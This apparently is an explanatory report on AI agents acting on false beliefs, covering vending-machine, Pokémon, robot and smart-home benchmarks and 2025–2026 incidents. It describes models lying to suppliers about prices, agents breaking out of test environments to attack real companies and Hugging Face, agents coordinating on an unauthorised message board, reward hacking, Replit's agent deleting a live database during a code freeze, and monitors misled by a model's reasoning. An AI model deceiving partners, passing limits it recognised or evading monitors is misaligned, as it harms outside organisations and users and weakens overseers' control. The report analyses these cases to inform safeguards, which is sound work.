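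By September 2026, Andon Labs was mainly describing a different kind of fault. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that an earlier distributor had charged it those lower prices "for months", although it had used that distributor for about three weeks. The report adds that models still misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

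### A policy that nobody looked up

Andon Labs has also kept testing agents in real businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, has a $100,000 budget and manages two human employees. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened in April, then lost track of it. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

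The policy was in Luna's memory throughout, but nothing made the agent retrieve it, just as Sonnet had never reread its daily summaries. In July, another employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". The agent may have failed to compare the two times, or it may have been lenient. News Anyway quotes Petersson as saying that a human manager would probably have dismissed the first employee much sooner.

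Switching from Gemini to GPT may have helped the company's café in Stockholm. According to notes on a talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026), the café lost 6,000 (currency not stated) over a few months under Gemini and seemed to do better in its first month or so under GPT. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because a café's takings also depend on the season and on how many people come to see the AI.

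### How one false belief spreads

Suppose a job has 100 steps and each one succeeds 98% of the time, whatever happened before it. The proportion of runs with no errors is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. This sounds disastrous, but the average run contains only two errors. A shopkeeper who misprices two orders out of 100 still has a business.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in long jobs they often aren't. Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, had agents build 17 web products through a series of feature requests and then checked the finished products with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. With independent failures, a 98% pass rate would give

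0.98³² ≈ 0.52

or 52% fully working builds. If both of the top figures belong to the same model, its failures were bunched together. More builds were perfect than independence predicts, and the faulty ones had more faults each, about 1.8 instead of 1.3. Some products may simply have been harder than others, which would also bunch the failures.

A false belief bunches errors in time, because later steps rely on it until something corrects it. In a simple model, an agent that is right about its situation has a probability p of forming a false belief at each step, and an agent with a false belief has a probability c of correcting it at each step. Over a long job,

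share of steps taken under a false belief = p ÷ (p + c)

With p at 2%, the results are:

| Chance of correction per step | Average steps until correction | Share of steps under a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 67% |

In all three cases, 13% of 100-step runs have no false beliefs, because that figure depends only on p. The cases differ in how much damage a mistake does. In the bottom row, a model that formed false beliefs half as often would still spend 50% of its steps with a false belief. Raising the chance of correction from 1% to 10% would reduce the share to 17% without any change in p.

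A genuine false belief can also become harder to correct over time. After Sonnet had sent several notices that its business was closed, those notices were in its context window, and its next words depended on them. An agent that rereads its own notes has the same problem if they record a conclusion ("system failure") but not the observation behind it ("storage empty at 8:05").

A useful check therefore has to rely on something other than the agent's own text or another copy of the same model. In the simulation, a harness could block restocking until the delivery email had arrived, or could report the current storage contents and the time after every failed restocking attempt. These checks take only a few tokens each, and the second would have shown Sonnet the evidence against a system failure the first time it tried again after the goods arrived.

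## Language models directing robots, smart homes and game characters

When a language model steers a robot, each action changes what the model sees next, whereas a wrong answer to a question about a room doesn't change the next question. The robot's surroundings may also change while the model is still deciding. Researchers have tested how models cope with such changes in a children's game, in an office with a real robot, and in simulated homes and laboratories.

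### What Claude and Gemini saw in Pokémon

Testing navigation in Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, is cheaper than testing it with a robot because wrong turns break nothing. The player walks a character over a grid of square tiles through towns, caves and office buildings. Long runs still cost about $1,500 per 50,000 steps, according to *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on the game.

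In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic started a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. Joel Z, an independent engineer, then did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. *Is Gemini Now Better Than Claude at Pokemon* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the two harnesses, the software that connects each model to its game. Claude received screenshots overlaid with a coordinate grid, and a tool walked the character to any reachable tile Claude selected. According to Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, Claude could also get the character's coordinates from the game's memory. Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text map, and it could call a second copy of Gemini to work out a route.

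A commenter on Bradshaw's post pointed out that Claude's route-finding tool reached only tiles on the current screen, so Claude had to work out how to get round a long wall itself. Gemini's tool could plot a path across half a map, as long as Gemini had already explored that area.

When Bradshaw posted, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, yet Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game. Joel Z said this did not show that Gemini was the better player. He was still changing the harness during the run, and he occasionally intervened, as he acknowledges in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page of answers to viewers. Gemini finished the game in May 2025, also with help from a copy of the model that specialised in boulder puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*. Without a refined harness, models from Anthropic,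 Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins.

### Missing the switch or losing the map

Many of Claude's early mistakes came from misreading the screen. Hershey described it trying to walk into walls. Later harnesses made up for some of this misreading. According to a list of changes for Opus 4.5 quoted by Levine, a forum commenter, the harness marked tiles that spin or teleport the character as off limits because the model could not recognise them.

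Better vision would not have fixed all of Claude's mistakes in Pokémon. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes Claude returning to a town after failing to get through a cave called Mt. Moon. Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through and deleted all its notes on the cave. Like the vending-machine agent that believed it had closed its business, Claude acted on a false belief about its situation, but Claude also lost notes that would have helped it.

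*A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026) follows three later models and lets readers roughly separate the two kinds of failure. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in an office tower looking for a key card that was lying on the floor. It often failed to notice the card, sometimes mistook it for a person, and kept rechecking floors it had already searched. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. There it mainly struggled to keep track of a layout that its own actions changed. It could not match its switch presses to the barriers, and it wrote the mistakes into its notes.

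Near the end of the game, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches in a cave called Victory Road. According to the post, neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the switches. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. A commenter who had watched the stream disagrees about the cause, writing that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration or an item. The commenter adds that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the description while tidying its notes.

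Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Vision was no longer the obstacle by then, because the model could identify the switches without the zoom tool that Hershey had added. It still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left, although its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch there.

The comparison between models is rough because each played the game essentially once and the harness changed from run to run. Opus 4.7 could save screenshots and press more buttons per turn, but it no longer had visual hints or a second copy of Claude to criticise its play. It was also lucky that it threw away an item early on that earlier models had used to escape from caves, because escaping reset the puzzles inside.

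### Playing from screenshots alone

Anthropic says that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game data. The company did not publish how many steps or attempts it took. A blogger checked the claim for the beginning of the game in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* (2026). On each turn, the harness gave the model one screenshot and the notes the model had written. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

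That is a large advance on the models that could not leave the bedroom, but Fable 5 did not learn the whole map from the screen. It planned an errand in its reasoning 141 turns before any mention of it in the game, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore what it remembered about Pokémon games. A model can learn which town comes next from the many Pokémon walkthroughs online, but these are less useful for dealing with the tile in front of the character. Fable 5 had to bump into a ledge before it noted that the character could only cross ledges downwards. It then stopped trying to climb them.

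The same blogger had earlier tried a small model on his own computer. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on them instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns. He then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and retest them.

### A robot that passes the butter

Andon Labs, which created the vending-machine test, also put language models in charge of a real robot. Its test, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), used a small wheeled machine, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The robot's own software built the map, tracked its position and avoided obstacles. The language model chose actions such as driving a set distance, turning by a given angle, going to map coordinates, taking a photo or sending a message.

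The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers tested five parts of the job separately, then the whole delivery. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
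| Pick out the bag likely to contain butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Cover a long route in moves of up to 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Three other models did worse, averaging 7% to 27%. Each model tried each task only five times, so a single run changes its score on that task by 20 percentage points. Gemini succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs and Claude in 11, a difference too small to rank them. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

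On the long route, models made the typical spatial error of repeatedly choosing targets on a straight line to the destination, whether or not a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues judged that even Claude's 60% was mostly luck. After several failed attempts, the robot would drift around a corner and happen to end up within 4 metres of the kitchen. The 4-metre limit originally applied to the whole delivery, but models failed so consistently that the researchers couldn't test the later steps. They removed it from the other tasks, which let the robot's own route planner handle more of the navigation.

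Another error needed only addition to avoid. Claude was looking at the packages and wanted a better view of one bag. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, decided that it had gone too far, and turned 90 degrees to the left twice. It then wrote "I'm lost!" and decided to return to its charging dock. Counting right turns as positive, the robot's direction had changed by

45 − 90 − 90 = −135 degrees

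so turning 135 degrees to the right would have brought the packages back into view. All three turns were in the context window.

None of the models noticed that the user had left the place marked on the map. This error resembles reusing an expired parking report, but here the robot's camera showed the change. Not every failure was spatial. Grok 4 announced one delivery and headed back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

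The models also had trouble accounting for the kind of body they were controlling. One sent the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Even after that, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove the robot closer to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge.

### Newer agents in simulated homes and laboratories

The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 11 kinds of task, including photographing identity cards, identifying partly hidden objects, running biology experiments, building with LEGO and managing a smart home. The arms, homes and laboratories in the experiments were simulated, although the paper's abstract describes real robotic arms, cameras and sensors. The agents were Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models in Codex, and some of these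 models in three other harnesses. After each action, the agent received new images, readings or error messages. A separate program scored the result using the correct state, which was hidden from the agent. Each agent had only 10 to 30 cases per task.

The smart home has 39 devices, and its temperature, humidity, light and air quality keep changing as the agent works. For each task, let q be the share of criteria that the agent meets in a category and w the weight of that category:

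score = sum of (w × q) ÷ sum of w

The weights are 45 for the outcome, 25 for safety, 20 for timing, 10 for recovering from faults and 10 for running without errors. If a task includes all five categories, an agent that meets every criterion except the timing ones still scores 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

The average scores therefore hide many timing failures. Fifteen of the tasks had timing criteria. Opus 5 in Claude Code met all of a task's timing criteria on 10 of them, and Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so on 8 each. Yet Sol had the highest overall score, at 95.2%, compared with 93.6% for Opus and 92.4% for Astra. The difference between 10 and 8 is too small to show that Opus is better at timing. Two agents that each succeeded on 60% of such tasks, independently of each other, would differ by at least two tasks out of 15 more than half the time.

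### Scheduling an action and getting the result

An agent in this home can read the simulated time and schedule actions for later, so it doesn't need to keep time on its own. The agents in Codex and Claude Code often scheduled an action, but at the later check the device was in the wrong state or the room had not reached the required conditions by the deadline.

Suppose a bedroom has to be at 20 degrees by 22:00, and warming it takes 40 minutes. An agent that schedules the heater for 21:55 has made a valid tool call, and the heater will come on as scheduled, but the room will still be too cold at 22:00. The agent has to estimate how long heating takes, count back from the deadline, and check the temperature early enough to act on the reading. Astra is good at keeping to a requested working time, but that doesn't require forecasting how a room will change.

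Pending actions create a further problem because conditions can change before they run. If someone opens a window after the agent has scheduled the heater, the agent may have to cancel or change the plan. The simulated home has a page that lists all pending actions, so the agent doesn't have to remember them, but it does have to check the page.

Other failures depended on the harness. In Hermes, agents sometimes never scheduled the later actions at all. In Pi, failed requests to the model interrupted some runs. The overall smart-home scores show how much the harness can matter:

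| | Codex or Claude Code | Pi | Hermes | Factory Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 93.6% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 92.8% | 67.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.4% | 99.1% | not tested | not tested |

Opus 5's score fell by about half in Factory Droid, although the model was the same. Dai and colleagues do not explain the drop, so we can't attribute it to a poor understanding of time.

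Agents did better at deciding how long to watch a hospital patient's recorded vital signs before making a diagnosis. When Sol could choose, it looked at an average of 6.4 further hours of data and put a correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 53% when the researchers made it look at 9 hours. The difference is probably one patient in 30, but Sol did no worse with less data.

### Two arms and a pile of bricks

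Some of the laboratory and LEGO tasks let the agent use two robotic arms. Two arms can get in each other's way, and one may have to hold an object steady while the other works on it. Agents used both arms in 15 of 50 cases and failed in 7 of those. Astra had two failures, both collisions, and Opus 5 had five. In four of Opus 5's failures, one arm failed to support or line up the object for the other, and in the fifth the arms acted in the wrong order.

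Dai and colleagues conclude that Astra struggles to move two arms at once, while Opus struggles to make them work together. Seven failures are too few to support that, especially since Astra used both arms only six times.

Precision was also a problem with one arm. A LEGO structure passed only if every brick was within 3 millimetres of its correct position. Astra built 50% of the structures correctly in Codex but 10% in Pi, and Opus 5 built 25% correctly in Claude Code. The models often could not tell from the camera images that two bricks were overlapping instead of locked together. In a separate test with partly hidden objects, they did not take more pictures when more of the object was hidden.

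When a structure moved by accident, some agents kept using its old position. Astra treated a drift of about 21 millimetres as minor settling and reused its earlier coordinates. In two cases, supporting bricks had shifted by about 7 centimetres, but Opus 5 reported that it had recovered and planned to put the next brick where the support used to be. The published counts of these accidents don't add up, with 11 outcomes for Opus's 10 cases and 6 for Astra's, so they can't show how often this happens.

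### Training on video and action

LeCun has responded to such failures by training a different kind of model. His group at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025, after training it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts how a scene will change after each possible movement, and a planner chooses the movement whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In Meta's tests, it picked up and placed objects with robotic arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

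A vision-language-action model, or VLA, learns to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA called MolmoAct with general language models on simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The language models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks when they chose every arm movement themselves, and far more when they could accept, edit or replace MolmoAct's proposed movements. But on the 40 standard tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any language model supervising it. The strongest language model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, overrode MolmoAct too often.

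The result changed on three new tasks, where MolmoAct alone completed none. Several language models succeeded some of the time by correcting it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model had only 36 runs, but the results are consistent with a broader review of robotics by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that developers seldom show their robots handling new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, and calls this the main bottleneck.

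A third option is to train a language model further on robotics data. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had such training, averaged 27% on Butter-Bench, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%. This is weak evidence against the training, because Gemini ER responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and may be based on Flash rather than Pro.

### Attaching a compass, a map or a planner

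The alternative is to keep the general language model and give it better instruments. Berman and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot dog. The language model told the robot how fast to walk and turn, and a separate pretrained controller handled the walking. Across 11 navigation tasks, the main bottleneck was keeping track of where the robot was. Adding a line of text with the robot's heading in degrees, information Claude lacked when it lost the packages, improved the results of every model configuration tested. It helped more than a depth overlay or a crosshair did.

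For the robotic arm, the most useful addition was a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to find out what object was at a point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Longer reasoning made little difference to most results.

A map helped much less without a planner. In one test, the model saw an overhead plan of a corridor and had to issue all its commands in advance. With practice, models learned a simple L-shaped corridor, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any attempt after 20 practice runs. The models seem to have learned one sequence of moves instead of a general way to plan a route. A conventional program could find a route on that map, as the robot's software did in Butter-Bench.

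Instruments and planners have not solved the problem in real buildings. Berman and colleagues also asked models to walk a physical robot dog once around an office corridor, and all of them failed, whatever harness and aids they had. Some passed an opening without turning. Others estimated that they were well into a corridor they had not yet entered. In a different run, Grok 4.1 Fast drove the robot at a glass door because its target was reflected in the glass.

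A separate controller has to do some of the work in any case, because language models are too slow. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 corrections a second. The models tested manage one action every 2.5 to 5 seconds, more than 200 times too slow, so the simulation was paused while they decided. A language model can avoid the delay by writing the control program in advance. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, working alone, programmed a robot dog at least as successfully as two teams of people.

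Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind already combine a language model that plans with a VLA that moves the robot. The results from 2025 and 2026 favour this combination over either part alone, at least for unfamiliar tasks. Something still has to keep track of position and pending actions, and for now ordinary software does that more reliably than the language model.

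## Agents that acted on live systems during tests or practice runs

A software agent, like a robot, can be wrong about where it is. Developers often keep a test copy of a system alongside the live one that customers use. A command that empties a database works on either and may return the same text in both cases. The agent then has to use the rest of its context window to work out which database it emptied.

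In 2025 and 2026, several agents damaged or broke into live systems during tests, trials or routine tasks. An agent may do this because it mistakes a live system for a practice one, because an instruction has dropped out of its context, or because it pursues its goal past a limit it has acknowledged in its reasoning. The people who set up the task may also have made a mistake. These causes can overlap, but they need different fixes.

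### What Anthropic told its models

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. By then, Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

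All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The model gets an invented scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for these tests, and neither company knew it was open. The models had gone through their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions.

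### Three models on the open internet

In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its intended target, found the real company and attacked it in four separate runs. It obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

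Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. Real systems would also have shown 2026, so the date was no evidence of a simulation. Gemini 3 had made a similar mistake when it refused to accept that the year was 2025. Mythos 5 never reconsidered its conclusion, and when real machines started installing its code, it assumed they were scripted.

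An unreleased research model broke into one company's application after it failed to reach its intended target. For most of the run, it treated the machines it found as simulated. Then it noticed that one of them belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic initially judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It thought the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

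### What the models believed

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claims about what Claude believed, writing that it should not have made them so strongly on the basis of Claude's own statements. By then, its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and edited the models' evidence to test whether their behaviour changed.

Mistaking the internet for a simulation does not seem to fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible real harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had also written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

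Anthropic identifies two faults in this behaviour, recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on). To test for bias, the researchers showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the fresh copies saw neither the task nor the statement that there was no internet. A model has some reason to interpret an ambiguous sign as part of a simulation when its developer has just told it that the environment is simulated.

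The record doesn't show what Mythos 5 believed. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it no outside observer would see its reply. Its activations were only weak evidence that its statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company was reachable and had the right name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

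The research model's good behaviour may have been luck. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic reran parts of its transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. This result removes much of the support for the July suggestion that newer models stop on their own.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

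The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 a live internet connection in its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions, so a false statement about internet access can't explain every case. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

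OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. They found no open connection and had to break out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

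Agents often wrote in the transcripts that Hugging Face was outside the task, and the investigators saw no case in which an agent decided that attacking it was an intended part of the test. This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent refused to join the attack. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its own task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

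This evidence is limited because the investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, to analyse the huge record. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them. But the agents' quoted reasoning is explicit, and OpenAI independently published similar passages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, as a primary driver. It also blames persistence, unauthorised communication and agents' habit of adopting one another's goals. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up far more often than the other 700:

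(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as often

The task being impossible may not fully explain this, because an agent that can't finish also has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of persistence. In one training task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular "updated" time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward.

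The agents also misunderstood how they would be graded, although they knew Hugging Face was real. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they got each flag, so many of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Correct information about the grader might have prevented much of the attack, but the agents would still have cheated.

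### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

Agents have caused similar trouble in ordinary work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to Lemkin, it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him he could not restore the data, but he did.

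The agent said afterwards that it saw empty results from the database and panicked. That account is weak evidence of the cause, and it doesn't establish whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy. The agent mentioned the freeze in its apology, so the instruction was probably still in its context. The damage was possible because the setup let an agent doing development work change live data.

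In a February 2026 case, the agent does seem to have lost the instruction. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, and the software compressed the earlier conversation into a summary. Yue said the summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

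Yue's test misled her because the test inbox was too small to trigger the compression that caused the failure. Nothing in her account suggests that the agent thought it was still working on the test inbox.

### Four explanations compared

| | Mistook live for test | Lost an instruction | Passed a limit it had recognised | Error in the setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, but assumed permission | No sign | Unclear, as the prompt set no scope | Open connection, no stated scope |
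| Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear | No sign | Partly | Open connection, no stated scope |
| Anthropic's research model | Apparently, until it stopped | No sign | Unclear | Open connection, no stated scope |
| OpenAI's agents | No sign | No sign | Yes | Impossible tasks, missed warnings |
| Replit's agent | Unclear | Unlikely | Probably | Agent could change live data |
| Yue's OpenClaw agent | No sign | Yes | No sign | Approval depended on the agent's context |

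Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, long enough for agents to lose track of instructions, but nothing in its account suggests this happened. Instead, the agents kept relying on the statement about internet access after the evidence had contradicted it, much as the vending-machine agent kept treating its business as closed while the daily fees continued.

Human error appears in every row, but it mostly explains how an agent was able to cause harm, and less often why it did. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 exercise with several models, giving each the same flawed setup. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a difference that the shared setup can't explain.

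### Who should have set the limits?

Deven Desai, a professor of law and ethics at Georgia Tech, argues in *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that AI agents don't go rogue. He writes that if people don't specify what software may do, they should not be surprised when it tries every available way to reach its goal. He names the problem after a 1983 film in which a computer playing a war game nearly starts a nuclear war.

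Desai's argument fits Opus 4.7 well, because the model's prompt set no scope and the model responded to clues about permission. It fits the other cases less well, because Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents to wait for approval, and OpenAI's instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag. Desai's argument is stronger if a "limit" means a restriction that the software enforces. Replit's agent could not have deleted the database without write access, however it interpreted the code freeze.

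In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objects to how people describe these incidents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, had written of agent "civilizations" in which some agents sacrificed themselves for the swarm. Olson argues that such language credits software with feelings and distracts from the people at OpenAI who failed to use proper safeguards.

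Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

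Patel replies that the behaviour is hard to make sense of without words such as "intention" and "motivation". Patel has a point, because describing an agent as pursuing a goal helps to predict that it will look for another route when the first is blocked. This description doesn't require the agent to feel anything. It also doesn't excuse OpenAI, since a company that knows its agents behave this way has more reason to act on an early warning.

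### Recognising a test

Better situational awareness would probably make an agent less likely to mistake a real company for a simulated one, but it could also help the agent recognise when researchers are testing it. If the agent then behaves better than it would elsewhere, researchers learn little from the test about how it will act in real use.

In the recreated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions against a real company. It could also understate the risk if a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 said it had. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

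A model can act safely without being sure whether its target is real. As with a tool result that may have expired, it can weigh the likely harm of going ahead against what would be lost by stopping. Stopping would mean a failed exercise, while going ahead could expose a real organisation's data. Even at a 5% chance that the target is real, one such attack in 20 would hit a real target. Mythos 5 had already written that the attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, so even a modest doubt that the target was simulated should have been enough to make it stop.

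A model that followed this rule would behave much the same in a realistic test as on a live system, so its test results would be a better guide to its conduct. But the tests would measure its hacking ability less well, because the model would abandon many convincing simulations. Testers can avoid this problem by naming in the prompt the machines that the model may attack. The model can then do its best against those machines and leave all others alone, without having to decide which are real.

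### Instructions, barriers and monitors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for the outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual filters. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It should phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim that there is no access. If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim is false and the model has to guess what follows from that.

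The testers should also verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and that every task has a solution. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of scope. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A simple rule that checks each network address against a list of permitted ones avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

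Both companies also blame some of their training tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its environment and attack outside systems, and it misbehaved more than any of the company's production models. In spring 2026, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments as faulty and removed them until they were fixed.

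OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting their internet access and expanding its monitoring. In August, it said that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they could move to more secure environments. Preliminary experiments also suggest that OpenAI's test conditions made its models much more likely to break into systems outside the task. With the harness and system prompt that customers use, the rate could fall to less than 1% of that under the simpler prompts used for research models. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt.

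Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised to Lemkin and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects customers even if the agent is wrong about which database it is using or ignores an instruction. Email software that held every deletion until Yue approved it would have helped her in the same way, however much of the conversation the agent had lost.
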